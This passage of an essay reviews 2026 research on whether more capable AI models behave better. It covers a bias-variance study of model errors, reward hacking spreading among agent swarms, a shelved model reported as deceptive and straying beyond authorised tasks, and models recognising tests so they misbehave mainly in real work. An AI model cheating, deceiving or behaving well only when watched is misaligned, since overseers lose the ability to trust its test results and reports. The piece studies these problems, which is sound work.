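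Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured models' errors instead of relying on impressions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they asked models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, which stays the same each time, and variance, which changes. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has only bias, while one that reads 3 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too low the other half has only variance. If a scale reads 1 kg too high half the time and 5 kg too high the other half, its average squared error is (1² + 5²)/2 = 13. Its average reading is 3 kg too high, so bias accounts for 3² = 9 of that and variance for the remaining 4. The researchers call the share due to variance error-incoherence, which here is 4/13, or about 31%.

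Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

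The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, the share of errors due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AIs' failures at hard tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

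A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper measures what share of a model's error is random, not how much error there is. A model that is almost always right can therefore score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and said the team had studied only one aspect of coherence.

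The more serious limitation is that the researchers measured bias only on tasks with a known right answer, and they believed the models had been trained towards roughly the right goal. They warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, the error this causes won't shrink as the model improves, and could eventually make up most of the error that remains. The experiments didn't test this case, which is the one Byrnes worries about.

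### The record in 2026

Companies now run AI models in large teams, and tests of one model at a time can miss how models behave together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

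The experiments show that a model's good behavior when tested alone is a poor guide to how it will behave in a group, just as a new employee's good record might be a poor guide to how they will behave in a corrupt office. The experiments don't show whether more capable models cheat more.

A newer AI model can behave worse than the one before it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests the company thought it had dealt with the problem.

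The episode also shows a flaw in the correlations above. Outside researchers mostly study models that companies have released, and companies hold back some models that behave badly. If the withheld models are among the most capable, studies of released models will make the link between capability and good behavior look stronger than it is.

Other evidence points to real improvement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The new models were also more capable, so ability and conduct improved together in this case. Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to agree more with people's moral intuitions. Mazeika and colleagues' finding about power gained by force, which covers models from several companies, is a third example.

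A good record is less reassuring if it results from limited ability. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the models' training to behave well. If METR is right, the next jump in ability could raise the risk even if the models behaved the same in tests.

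### Why the trend is hard to read

Developers change a model's intelligence and character with something close to a single set of adjustments, which nobody does with a child. Each new generation usually gets more computing power, more reinforcement learning on difficult tasks and revised training in good conduct. If it behaves better, the new conduct training may explain all of the improvement, and greater ability may even have worked against it. If it behaves worse, the company may have rewarded results too much and checked too little how the model achieved them.

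The best comparisons change only one thing, and switching reasoning on in a single model comes close to that. This slightly reduced cooperation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, so the effect on one kind of behavior doesn't predict the effect on another. Reasoning for longer is also only one kind of ability, and it doesn't change what the model has learned.

The number of independent cases is also smaller than the number of models. The 27 models in Ren and colleagues' honesty study came from five families. Models from one company share methods and often data, so a single decision at that company can move several points on the graph at once. This is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from these models to all AI systems.

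More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. Suppose a weak model misbehaves 10% of the time and can't tell a test from real work. A stronger model misbehaves 20% of the time in real work, but it recognises 70% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Researchers will see the stronger model misbehave in only 6% of tests and conclude that it behaves better, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real work.

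Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it affects their results less than most. Their models had to work on whatever they chose, and it is much less obvious which of two ordinary questions a model is supposed to prefer than what it is supposed to say when asked whether it would let people switch it off.
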